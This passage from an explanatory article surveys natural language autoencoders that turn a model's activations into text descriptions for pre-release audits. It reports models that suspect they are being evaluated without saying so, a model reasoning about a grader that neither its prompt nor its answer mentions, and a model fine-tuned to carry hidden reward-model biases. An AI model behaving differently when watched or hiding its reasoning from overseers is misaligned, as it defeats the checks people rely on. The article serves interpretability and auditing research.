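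Edited descriptions also provide some causal evidence. In one experiment, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Claude Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activation. Odd answers became more common than after a change in a random direction. Nothing in the edit specified which number to choose, so it seems to have altered something the model used in deciding. But the behaviour was fragile, and they couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

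### The case for using them in audits

The developers mainly argue that auditors often don't know what to ask. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect, and then find, training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Finding the faulty data independently confirmed that the descriptions were useful, despite any errors in them.

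They also tested whether descriptions reveal that a model suspects it is being evaluated. They sampled 50 tokens per transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned a test. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never voiced a suspicion. Steering the target's activations towards or away from evaluation awareness moved the rate in the expected direction on all six evaluations tested, which suggests that the verbalizer was not just recognising famous benchmarks by itself.

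The verbalizer's own knowledge is harder to exclude in a third case. Agents had to work out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. Its developers had trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the cause without searching the training data, and some descriptions named the study. But the verbalizer began as a copy of this model, so it had also learned about the study. An auditor can use the information whichever copy it came from. To show that a particular activation represented the study, one would have to run the same verbalizer on activations from a version of Haiku 3.5 that had never seen the documents, as Li and colleagues did with invented people.

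*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder trained for one model works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it with little loss of explained variance. Auditors can therefore avoid training a new autoencoder for each version, but explained variance could stay high even if the autoencoder's descriptions missed what the fine-tuning changed.

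Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, make a stronger comparison with the input text. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or a writer's native language. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when given descriptions of its activations than when given the text. The text must have contained the information, and the larger Claude Opus 4.8 recovered much more of it from the text. But Qwen couldn't report it when asked, so the descriptions passed the test that the earlier benchmark failed.

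### Varying the width

Several experiments vary how much information can pass through part of a verbalizer. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses a small network to translate one model's activations into input for another, and varies the width of that network's middle layer.

| Width of middle layer | Word overlap with the correct answer | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.258 | 0.345 |
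| 2,048 | 0.259 | 0.352 |
| 3,072 | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| No bottleneck | 0.296 | 0.353 |

The curve is flat from 1,024 to 3,072, so any rise before it levels off would have to be at smaller sizes. The version without a bottleneck also has more trainable weights, which could account for its higher word overlap. Passing the verbalizer 128 vectors instead of 8 didn't help either. The vectors all come from the same activation, so extra ones can't add information.

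Bazzani and Mossing instead widened the input by giving the verbalizer activations from 28 layers, which helped it find secret words that were easier to read in early layers. They also averaged activations over windows of up to 256 tokens, which reduces the compute needed to cover a long transcript. Averaging over $w$ tokens shrinks a feature that appears at only one token to $1/w$ of its size, while a feature present at every token keeps its size. Accordingly, the verbalizer recovered secret words less well as the window grew. It got better at detecting fabricated information until the window extended beyond the fabricated passage.

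Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that compressing finished descriptions to two or three sentences substantially lowered the explained variance. This test falls short of a bottleneck sweep because a verbalizer trained to write short descriptions might choose better sentences, and a reconstructor trained on them might recover the activations more accurately.

A proper sweep would retrain both models with descriptions limited to, say, 10, 30, 100 and 300 tokens. Predicting the average activation gives one baseline, and pairing descriptions with the wrong activations would give another. A third should come from a model that sees only the input text and writes descriptions of the same length, trained with the same reward. It should be a different model from the target, since a copy would compute the target's activations while reading. If its descriptions explained 0.50 of the variance at 100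 tokens and the verbalizer's explained 0.60, only the additional 0.10 would require anything beyond what that model could infer from the text.

Text has one advantage over a bottleneck of continuous numbers, which is that its capacity is finite. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 500 tokens can carry at most $500 \log_2 100{,}000$, or about 8,300 bits. A tighter estimate is possible because the verbalizer assigns a probability to every description it writes. Researchers could train a second language model on the descriptions alone and compare the two probabilities:

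$$I(H;Z) \ \le\ \mathbb{E}\,\log_2 \frac{p(z \mid h)}{r(z)}$$

Here $p(z \mid h)$ is the probability the verbalizer gives description $z$, and $r(z)$ is the probability the second model gives it. If these are $2^{-300}$ and $2^{-380}$, the description counts as 80 bits, regardless of its length. Alemi and colleagues used the same bound for noisy bottlenecks, with a Gaussian instead of a language model.

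### Where the tools stand in late 2026

More training doesn't reliably make the descriptions more useful. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, every evaluation improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and the methods Qwen used to solve mathematics problems. They suggest that further training may replace details useful to an auditor with details that explain more variance.

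Rewarding true claims in a short final phase made the descriptions more accurate, but rewarding them throughout training made the descriptions vague. The reward covers only claims that a judge can check against the text, so it can't directly improve claims about the model's internal computation.

Compute is another limit. Describing one activation takes about 500 tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe the activation at every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

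Anthropic nevertheless uses these tools to audit models before release. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the tools helped researchers find cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned one.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so reading a model's written reasoning may reveal less. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor a model's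 activations directly.
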